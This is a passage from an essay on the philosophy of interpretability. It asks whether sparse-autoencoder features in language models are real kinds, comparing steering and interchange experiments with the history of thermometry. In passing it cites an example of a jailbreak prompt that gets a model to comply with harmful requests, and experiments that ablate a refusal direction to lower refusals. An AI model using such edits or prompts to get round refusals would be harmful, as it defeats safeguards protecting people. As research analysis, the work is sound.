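Gelfert's main counterexample comes from the transistor. Its inventors found that current flowed as though they had injected positively charged particles into the material. Engineers now control these "holes" routinely, but a hole is only a place where an electron is missing. Gelfert argues that holes are not entities, because no particular set of electrons makes up a given hole. The philosopher Falkenberg replies that such things are as real as a share price, and the blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010) supports this view.

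Like a hole, a feature depends on many parts acting together, but it is better defined. The decoder direction gives the exact contribution of every coordinate, so we know exactly what the researcher edited in a given run. It remains unclear whether the feature is a determinate kind. According to *Making the unreal real*, philosophers have recently added other marks of reality besides manipulation, including whether we can count the things. Features do poorly on that test because their number changes with the size of the dictionary.

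### From instances to types

Gelfert's objection suggests a general argument against treating features as types:

1. Every intervention edits particular activations in particular runs.
2. The edit and its effect are the same whichever class we put those activations in.
3. The experiment therefore does not show which class they belong to.
4. The type is therefore something the researcher adds.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The nurses", replaces the value along some direction with the one from "The nurse", and finds that the model now prefers "is" to "are". The edited activation belongs to the classes of plural nouns, plural subjects, words ending in *s* and names of occupations, and the result is consistent with the direction representing any of them.

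The argument is right about a single experiment, but it also applies to the rest of science. The physicists sprayed particular positrons onto a particular ball, and chemists learn about gold from particular samples. In each case someone proposes a kind, and further experiments can show that the proposal is wrong. The fourth step does not follow, because the network can still treat the members of a proposed class alike.

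Inferring a kind from its instances has requirements, though. Gelfert says that experimenters must be able to identify further instances and tell successful manipulations from failures. For a feature, this means specifying in advance which activations count as instances and what the edit should do to them. The edit must then work on new instances, and some tests must distinguish the proposed class from rival classes. If the direction is for plural subjects rather than words ending in *s*, the edit should also work on "The women".

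A suitable edit to the activations can settle a question that reading them leaves open. The two networks in the earlier four-object example have identical activations, but a later neuron responds to all blue objects in one network and only to blue squares in the other. Suppose a researcher changes the colour coordinate of a red circle, (−1, −1), to that of a blue object, giving (1, −1). The blue neuron in the first network turns on, while the blue-square neuron in the second, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), stays at zero. The edit shows that "blue" is a class for the first network's neuron but not for the second's.

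New test instances have to be chosen carefully. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) wanted to test a published set of features for subject–verb agreement, but the published training and test sets used the same twenty groups of nouns, and 113 of the 120 test items repeated material from the training set. Success on those items would not have shown whether the features concerned grammatical number or only those nouns, so Che and Li made 88 new groups and kept 58 of them for the final test.

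### Three rungs of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals to show which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a "jailbreak" prompt gets it to comply.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
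|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | What change would have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | That change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

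Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A latent's label is on the lowest rung, even if it predicts the latent's activity perfectly. Ablation, steering and interchange are on the second rung because they show how an edit changes the output on average over a set of prompts. Danilov and colleagues write that steering shows causal relationships, which is true of the edits they made. But "the model has a refusal feature" usually also means that the model's own refusals depend on that feature. An edit that causes refusal does not show this, because the model may ordinarily refuse through a different mechanism.

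Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as saying more than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". That share depends on how they interpreted those verbs, and they blame the field's unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

Counterfactual claims are on the highest rung, but each concerns only one prompt in one run, so it is a claim about an instance. Joshi and colleagues say that extending it to other inputs takes a structural model, which describes which variables affect which. A claim about a type needs that kind of extension, however strong the evidence is for each case.

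Researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one edit and see what happens, whereas doctors can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. It is harder to decide which edit matches a question posed in words, such as what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised a name.

### Steering beyond the natural range

Che and Li studied this problem with two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. One is more active on known entities, such as a film whose director the model can name, and the other on unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They also found that steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline to answer. They seemed to have found part of how a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

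Che and Li reproduced these results in the chat version of the model. On 800 new entities, the known-entity latent ranked a known entity above an unknown one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity latent did the reverse about 75% of the time. They then steered with the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions about unknown entities, adding a vector about twice as long as the activations. The model abstained, for example by saying that it did not know, in 79.0% of responses, up from 33.0% without steering.

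This steering raised the latent to about 118 at the last token of the entity's name. Without steering, its median at that token was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. On 400 new questions, Che and Li therefore set the latent at that token alone to either a high natural value or the value reached by steering.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | – |
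| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the natural value's effect is −1.2 to +4.2 points, so the effect may be zero. Even the extreme value had much less effect than full steering, which also edited the tokens after the name.

Che and Li suggest that very large edits may affect abstention through computations that the latent's natural variation never engages. That is possible, but a weak effect that stays constant across the whole range could also explain their figures. For a typical question, raising the latent from its unedited value to 15.5, an increase of about 11, raises abstention by about 0.14 points per unit. Raising it from 15.5 to 117.8, an increase of about 102, raises abstention by about 0.10 points per unit. The first rate is uncertain enough that the two could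 be the same. Under either explanation, the latent's natural variation explains little of the model's abstention.

One experiment tested the known-entity latent using common and rare names for the same thing. Gemma answers more accurately when a question calls a game Battlefield Play4Free than when it calls it BFP4F, and common names also raise the latent's value. Over 500 pairs, the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire activation at one token from the common-name run into the rare-name run improved accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value changed it by −0.2 points. The latent therefore apparently carried none of the advantage, although the full activation at that token carried nearly all of it.

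Edits within the natural range can have large effects. As a check on the method, Che and Li found a direction for refusing instructions and set it to the average value it had on prompts that the model refused. This raised refusals on 100 other prompts by 29 points.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure how much of a behaviour a feature carries, Che and Li compare pairs of prompts. The target prompt $c_1$ tends to produce the behaviour, and the comparison prompt $c_0$ does not. For abstention, $c_1$ asks about an unknown entity and $c_0$ about a known one. $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ are the feature's natural values on the two prompts, and $Y_{ij}$ is the average amount of the behaviour on prompts of type $c_i$ with the feature set to $Z_j$. For example, $Y_{01}$ is the average on comparison prompts that have been given the target's value. The natural difference is

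$$\Delta = Y_{11} - Y_{00} .$$

Installation puts the target's value into the comparison run, and removal puts the comparison's value into the target run. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural difference:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y_{01} - Y_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y_{11} - Y_{10}}{\Delta} .$$

An installation score of 1 means the feature's value is enough to produce the whole difference, and a removal score of 1 means that taking that value away eliminates the difference.

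Rescue tests whether an earlier change affects the behaviour through the feature. The researcher edits the target run at an earlier point, which changes both the feature and the behaviour, and then restores the feature's natural value later in the run. If $Y_U$ is the average behaviour after the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ is the average after the restoration, the score is the fraction of the damage that the restoration repairs:

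$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{Y_{U+R} - Y_U}{Y_{11} - Y_U} .$$

One example is a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, which Che and Li found by subtracting the average activation on known entities from the average on unknown ones. The model abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, for a score of 160/179 = 0.89. Removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities only from 299 to 287, for a score of 12/179 = 0.07. The earlier edit reduced abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought them back to 262, for a rescue score of 13/50 = 0.26.

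| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two entity latents account for little of the difference in abstention. The estimates are imprecise because there are only 148 pairs, and the interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34. That latent might therefore account for none of the difference or as much as a third, but almost certainly not most of it.

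The agreement latents do far better. Marks and colleagues had identified them as helping to match a verb to its subject at six places in a small model. Copying their values from a run on "The nurse" into a run on "The nurses" makes the model favour "is" over "are" almost as strongly as it naturally does after "The nurse". The natural difference is 7.32 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token). Random sets of latents, matched for number and frequency, shifted the preference by 0.28–0.65 logits, although the edits to them were about half as large.

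The comparison with the entity latents is not quite fair, because it compares one latent at one layer with 147 latents at six places. Verb agreement is also a simpler behaviour than admitting ignorance. Che and Li got the good result with the whole group of latents and did not test them individually. If the experiment supports a type for grammatical number, the type's instances are joint states of many latents, and no single dictionary entry corresponds to the type.

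### How the value is written in

Setting a feature to a certain value is not a single, well-defined edit. Che and Li tried two ways of giving the agreement latents the values $a_i^*$ in place of their current values $a_i$. The first moves the activation along the decoder directions:

$$h' = h + \sum_i (a_i^* - a_i)\,d_i .$$

When the SAE re-encodes the edited activation, it does not return exactly the requested values, because the encoder has its own weights and the latents overlap. The second method therefore searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder return almost exactly those values.

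The second method matched the values thousands of times more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Removal hardly changed, at 0.95 and 0.98. Both methods nearly always made the model prefer the right verb, so just counting successes would not have revealed the difference.

The likely reason is that later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE encoder's output, and the two methods change the stream differently. If the feature were whatever the encoder detects, the more exact method should have reproduced the behaviour better. For these latents, the decoder directions seem closer to what the network uses.

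The effect of removing a feature also depends on the tokens and layers chosen. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while doing so at every token and layer lowered them by 45. A feature that seems unimportant at one token and layer may therefore be important across the whole run.

### Redundant routes and self-repair

The Llama direction scored high on installation and low on removal, while the Gemma direction did the opposite. Redundancy could produce the Llama pattern. Suppose that two components, A and B, both turn on for unknown entities. One model abstains if either is on, and another only if both are. A researcher who edits only A would get these scores:

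| Test of component A | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Installation: A on, B off | 1 | 0 |
| Removal: A off, B on | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue: both off, then A restored | 1 | 0 |

Component A has the same natural activity in both models, but each test gives opposite results between them. The Gemma direction resembles the right-hand column, including its low rescue score. The Llama direction fits the left-hand column on installation and removal, but its rescue score was only 0.26, and simple redundancy would predict a high one. Some of the earlier edit's effect must have reached the output by another route, or later layers may have responded to the edits.

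*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the case on the left overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the effect. It treats this as the main reason causal experiments fail to single out one explanation. SAEs have a different problem, which is that several dictionaries fit the same activations. Stricter limits on what counts as an explanation can help with that problem, but overdetermination calls for better-targeted interventions, such as editing A and B together.

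A network can also compensate for an edit during a run. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looks for the same effect in individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. If ablating a head removes its direct contribution of 2 logits to the correct token but the token's score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has repaired 1.5. The paper found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the repair was incomplete.

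An ablation that doesn't change a network's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the feature. Features are also harder to count if B takes over whenever A is missing. A and B could be one feature in two places if features are defined by role, but they would be two features if defined by direction.

### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues show how an interchange can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but does not affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but does not vary with the input. Exchanging either part alone has no effect on the output.

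The smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the number from input to output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the reading from a run on 3. The hidden activations for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), with readings of 0.71 and 2.12. The difference is 1.41, so the edit adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (1, 1, 0). The new activation is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the run on 3. The edit leaves the third unit unchanged and gets this result by using the variation in the disconnected first unit to turn on the dormant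 second unit.

The exchanged reading came from a real run, but the activation as a whole is unnatural because no input sets the second unit to 1. Keeping a single reading within its natural range therefore does not rule out the illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model has to predict "Mary", and it uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that seemed to carry this information. Swapping the activation's value along this direction between sentences reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But swapping the whole layer's activation increased the preference by 8%, which would be unexpected if the layer carried the information.

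This can happen because the MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the output. Exchanging the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%, which suggests that most of the effect came from the illusion. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the same check. Exchanging it reversed the model's preference both before and after they removed the disconnected part. Che and Li also edited the residual stream, so this kind of illusion is less likely to explain their results, though they do not rule out unnatural activations.

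In the three-unit network, the difference between the real direction and the illusory one depends partly on how we describe the network. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the unit that carries the number, without changing what the network computes. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. Whether a direction is the one the network uses can therefore depend on how we divide the network into parts, but a transformer's architecture sets some of those divisions.

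Searching for directions that change the output increases the risk of finding ones that work by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis showed a dead fish apparently responding to social scenes. Some causal methods similarly produce explanations for networks with random weights. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the network shows how well it does by chance.

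Even a sound edit can leave the choice of units open. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary for the task with Mary and John from what they already knew about the task. For example, its direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average over all prompts. They compared this dictionary with SAEs, whose latents were learned from the activations. Some SAEs trained on the task let them edit the names and their positions about as effectively as the purpose-built dictionary did. Successful edits with either one are evidence that GPT-2 keeps track of the names, but they give little reason to prefer one dictionary's units to the other's.

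## How far features resemble measured physical quantities

A thermometer measures something nobody can see, and an SAE latent can naturally be seen as doing the same. On this view, the latent is the instrument, its value is the reading, and the feature is the quantity it measures in the network. If the comparison holds, features can be determinate even though researchers know them only through particular readings, just as temperature is.

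Philosophers disagree on what counts as measurement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most accept that it involves interacting with a concrete system to represent aspects of it in abstract terms, such as numbers. Both an SAE and a randomly chosen direction meet this description. The history of the thermometer offers a more demanding standard, because for a long time scientists had several thermometers that disagreed and no independent way to tell which was right.

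### How temperature became measurable

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's philosophy book of that title, covers the history of thermometer scales. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Fixed points solved part of the problem. If ice always melts at one temperature and water always boils at another, any maker can mark those two levels 0 and 100 and divide the space between them into equal parts.

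Dividing a thermometer's scale into equal parts is correct only if the liquid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer marked this way shows 50, one filled with alcohol shows 44 and one filled with water shows 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which nobody could know without a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A scientist infers a hidden quantity X from a visible one, Y, through a law X = f(Y), but testing the law requires already knowing values of X.

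Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture he calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol thermometer and 19.2 on a water thermometer, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption.

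In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied details that should not matter, such as the glass in mercury thermometers.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250°C | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Two thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but didn't prove it was correct. Consistency mattered because of what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation.

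Regnault's air thermometer relied on mercury thermometers for a small correction, although his own tests had counted against them. This circularity did little harm, because mercury was reliable at the low temperatures involved and the final comparison did not depend on justifying each step. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: scientists start from an imperfect system, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. For example, people first judged heat by touch and made instruments that roughly agreed with their sensations. Isaac (2019) mentions in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that these instruments then showed caves to be warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder in summer.

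Scientists developed the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it together. William Thomson only later looked for an absolute temperature that would not depend on any particular thermometer (NYU's notes). Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that temperature remained the same concept through two radical changes in the surrounding theory. Interpretability researchers likewise don't need a finished account of what a feature is before they build instruments to detect one, but they do need some reason to think that different instruments detect the same thing.

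### Operationalism and retrained dictionaries

The physicist Percy Bridgman drew a more cautious lesson from measurement. His Harvard laboratory reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to apply it, a view known as operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes his main example, length. We can measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler but have to infer the distance to a remote star from its light. Bridgman held that these are two concepts and, strictly, should have two names.

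If a procedure defines the concept it measures, every sparse autoencoder training run defines its own features. The 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents each, would give about 1.6 million concepts for one layer of GPT-2. The results of two runs could not disagree, because their features would be different concepts. The philosopher Donald Gillies observed that there is also no point in asking whether a procedure is valid if it defines the concept.

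The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the aim of a simple, unified science. This objection matters in practice for features, because if Bridgman's strict view were right, everything a researcher learned about a latent would apply only to the dictionary it came from, and not to the next dictionary trained on the same network.

Bridgman allowed two procedures to share a name if they give the same numbers wherever both apply, though he saw this as a practical convenience. About 52% of the GPT-2 latents recurred in nearly every run, so perhaps half of them could share a name across runs. However, the seed studies mainly compared the latents' directions. To meet Bridgman's condition, matched latents would also have to give similar values on the same texts.

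Matching numbers alone don't show that two measurements are of the same thing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The match means nothing unless some concept relates the two readings. Similarly, a latent that tracks coffee and a latent that tracks cafés could have the same values on a set of texts if the texts always mention coffee and cafés together.

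Some later psychologists kept a milder form of operationalism, in which an operational definition provisionally states what researchers take as a sign of the thing they are studying. Lavoisier's definition of a chemical element as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed can work this way. Researchers can likewise provisionally treat a latent as a candidate feature, and a better dictionary or a failed prediction can overturn that judgment.

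### Scale, calibration and theory

When we measure a physical quantity, the numbers represent relations between the things measured. Isaac contrasts measuring students' heights with numbering students by the first letter of their names. A height twice as large means a student twice as tall, whether the unit is inches or centimetres, but it means nothing that one student's letter number is twice another's.

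Because a latent's decoder direction has length one, its value is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so a value of 10 adds a vector twice as long as a value of 5. For a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", this doesn't necessarily mean that a text with a value of 10 is twice as much about the bridge, or that the model is twice as sure that the bridge is the topic. Perrier (2025) similarly argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that lengths add up according to well-established axioms, but that the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering AI attributes such as capability and interpretability is often weak.

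Calibration corrects a reading for known errors in the instrument. Isaac gives the example of a caesium clock. The second is defined for atoms at absolute zero, which no clock can reach, so physicists use a model of the clock to correct its output. Shrinkage in an SAE can be corrected the same way. When one latent reconstructs an activation alone, its value is too low by half the penalty weight λ, so anyone who knows λ can add λ/2 back.

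Absorption is harder to correct. The latent for words beginning with S is zero on "short", and a researcher can call that an error only after deciding that "short" belongs to the type. Fixed points are also difficult to find. A standard sentence about the bridge produces a repeatable activation, but repeatability alone doesn't make it a fixed point. Boiling water was useful because scientists had reason to think that it had the same temperature in every workshop. Researchers are still trying to find out whether an English sentence and its Russian translation contain the same amount of a bridge feature. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features by the standards of several sciences, adds that researchers typically choose the threshold for counting a latent as "on" after seeing the data.

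Temperature also belongs to a theory that connects it with other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas. Early versions of that theory could be wrong. In 1821 Laplace defended air thermometers by assuming that heat was a fluid called caloric and deriving from this that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its temperature. Physicists later gave up caloric but kept the air thermometer, because Regnault's comparisons had not relied on caloric. The philosopher Thalos argues more generally that certifying a quantity as measurable is prior to theorising about it, though not necessarily earlier in time.

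The linear representation hypothesis is the closest thing to such a theory for features. It describes how features combine into an activation, but not which features exist or what each should do. Researchers can compute how an edit to the bridge latent changes the output in a given run, but they have no general law that predicts the change from the latent's value the way a gas law predicts pressure from temperature. The case for features therefore depends heavily on whether different instruments agree.

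### Why two SAEs are not independent instruments

Agreement between measurements is most convincing when the methods are unlikely to share an error. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the random jostling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan estimated it from the charge of an electron, which he measured with falling oil drops, where the same jostling was only a source of noise. Other estimates came from the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories but gave similar values, and Isaac takes such agreement as evidence of something fixed in the world.

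NYU's notes describe similarly varied methods for measuring temperatures beyond the range of ordinary thermometers. Scientists inferred an object's temperature from the expansion of air or platinum, the amount of ice the object melted, or the time it took to cool. Each method relied on an unproved assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly, but a mistake in one would not necessarily affect the others.

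Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually share their loss and their assumptions about geometry too. Suppose that the true strength of a feature is *t*, that the shared method adds an error *b*, and that the random starts add separate errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. The two readings and their difference are

$$r_1 = t + b + e_1, \qquad r_2 = t + b + e_2, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = e_1 - e_2 .$$

The shared error cancels out, so the two SAEs can match perfectly while both are wrong by *b*. Comparing seeds is like Regnault's comparison of two air thermometers, which could reveal inconsistency but not an error common to both. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. Chang also points out that Regnault's test might not have singled out one type of thermometer, since several types might each have been consistent but given different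 readings from one another. The same could happen with SAE designs, since ReLU and top-k SAEs can each give stable latents without giving the same ones.

Good scores also do not guarantee that two models agree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar errors, similarly reliable confidence intervals and similar resistance to noise, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the temperature. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable only if every model the training procedure would accept gives about the same value for the same observation, and concludes that these predictions do not count as measurements of temperature. Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error and sparsity can disagree in the same way.

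The air still had a definite temperature, and the dataset included it. Unstable measurements are therefore evidence against the instrument first. They become evidence against the quantity if better and more varied instruments also fail to agree, and researchers have not yet tested features that thoroughly. *Case Study* lists three methods whose results could be compared: SAEs, probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a property from activations) and analysis of the network's weights. It reports comparisons only between SAEs. It omits some work, such as Makelov and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with a dictionary built from knowledge of a task, but that comparison covered one narrow task.

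### What SAEs find in random networks

A kitchen scale should read zero when it is empty. Similarly, a feature detector should find no learned features in a network that has learned nothing, though thermometers don't face quite this test because every object has a temperature. Heap et al. ran the test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each.

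| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | They replaced all weights with noise that had the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors for reading and writing tokens |
| Before training | They used the model's own initial weights |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

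For each version, they trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and 32 were active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random latents from each SAE. It then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated a latent.

In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping label scores, and only the noise control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. In smaller models, the randomised versions had lower label scores than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

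Heap et al. used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random networks. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but tended to stay lower in random ones. The random networks seem to have produced mainly latents for particular words, while the trained ones also produced more abstract latents. The label scores did not reflect this difference, because "the word *coffee*" can be as accurate a label as "drinks that people have at breakfast".

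One reply is that the SAEs' latents correctly detect words even in random networks. If "coffee" always enters a network as the same vector, even random layers will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and a latent can detect the word from that pattern. Heap et al. raise this possibility and use small artificial examples to show that random networks could preserve or even increase sparse structure in their inputs. They leave open which explanation is right. The reply seems sound, but it supports only the claim that the latent detects a word, not the inference from a high label score to the conclusion that the network learned the feature.

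The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. Heap et al. mention a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words are sparse in a way that matches their meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

The frozen SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provide a random baseline for the SAE instead of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues randomised the network and found far fewer stable latents in the randomised GPT-2 than in the trained one. Agreement between seeds may therefore be a better sign of learned structure than label scores are, although Heap et al. measured label scores on different models.

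### Four failures and the choice of a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often group together as fragility. Each has a counterpart in thermometry.

| Failure | Example with a thermometer | Example with features |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Someone takes too few readings | A latent appears because of a small sample or an unlucky seed |
| Misspecification | A maker puts evenly spaced marks on a water thermometer | An SAE describes days of the week, which lie on a circle, by separate directions |
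| Non-identifiability | Mercury and alcohol both fit the fixed points but differ in between | A dictionary of objects and a dictionary of properties both rebuild the same activations |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | A doctor reports a high temperature as a measure of how ill a patient is | A researcher reports a readable property as one that the network uses |

More data and standard statistics help with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch. *Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because better estimates of uncertainty don't remove it. When several explanations fit, a researcher should report the whole class instead of picking one.

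For the comparison with random networks, the paper proposes a simple test. A researcher repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and counts the copies, *m*, that score at least as well as the original:

$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1} .$$

If three of 100 copies do as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applied the test to probes on every layer of BERT. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The words in a review already carry a lot of information about whether it is positive, and random layers can pass that information on. The test measures what training added to it, so these results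 do not show that BERT ignores sentiment or grammar.

A third experiment kept a model's trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. At the embeddings, the probes explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference between the two was far too large to be due to chance. So the trained layers contributed something, but much of the geographic information that the probes could read was already in the embeddings.

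The right null therefore depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether a finding depends on training. To test whether the layers build a bridge feature out of words, it is better to keep the trained embeddings, because a latent for the word "Gate" could come from those alone. If the claim is that one layer computes the feature, a researcher can randomise only that layer. *Dead Salmons* says that many such tests take little compute because they require no retraining. This is true for tests on a finished network, but here each random copy needs its own SAE, so 20 copies would mean training 20 new dictionaries.

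### Rotating the residual stream

20°C and 68°F are the same temperature on different scales. Directions involve a convention too, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

Let *R* be a rotation, which turns every vector without changing its length, and replace each activation *h* by *Rh*. Every part of the network that writes to the stream must now write a rotated vector. A part that reads the stream through a matrix *W* must use $WR^{\mathsf T}$ instead, where $R^{\mathsf T}$ reverses the rotation. It then receives the same numbers as before:

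$$(WR^{\mathsf T})(Rh) = Wh .$$

The output for any given text is therefore unchanged. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer, but this does not affect the result, because rotation preserves length and one can first move any step that treats the coordinates separately into the neighbouring matrices.

For example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn changes the activation to (−1, 3) and the direction to (−0.8, 0.6), but the reading is still 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. Rotating only the activation would give −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8, which is the reading along a different direction. Likewise, if a researcher rotates an SAE's encoder, decoder and offsets along with the activations, every latent keeps its values and the loss stays the same.

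Rotating the activation space preserves lengths, angles, latent values, the texts on which a latent is active and the effects of matching edits. Only the coordinates change, which is no reason to doubt that features exist, since a mountain also has different coordinates on different maps.

Rotation preserves angles, however, only because it preserves lengths. In a network without normalisation, stretching an axis to five times its length and dividing the corresponding reading weights by five would leave the output unchanged. In the earlier example, the directions for the bridge and Alcatraz were (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Stretching the second axis in this way would make them (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity would fall from 0.92 to 0 with no change in the network's output. Stretching a real transformer's stream would usually change its output, because normalisation depends on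 the length of the whole vector, so angles do have some meaning there. Still, the example is another reason to treat cosine similarity as evidence of sameness rather than its definition.

*Dead Salmons* lists random rotations both as a possible null and as a difference that an explanation may ignore. Which treatment is appropriate depends on the claim. A rotation is a good test of whether coordinate 300 has a meaning of its own. It can't test an SAE's latents in the same way, because an SAE trained on rotated activations should do just as well.

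### Exact access

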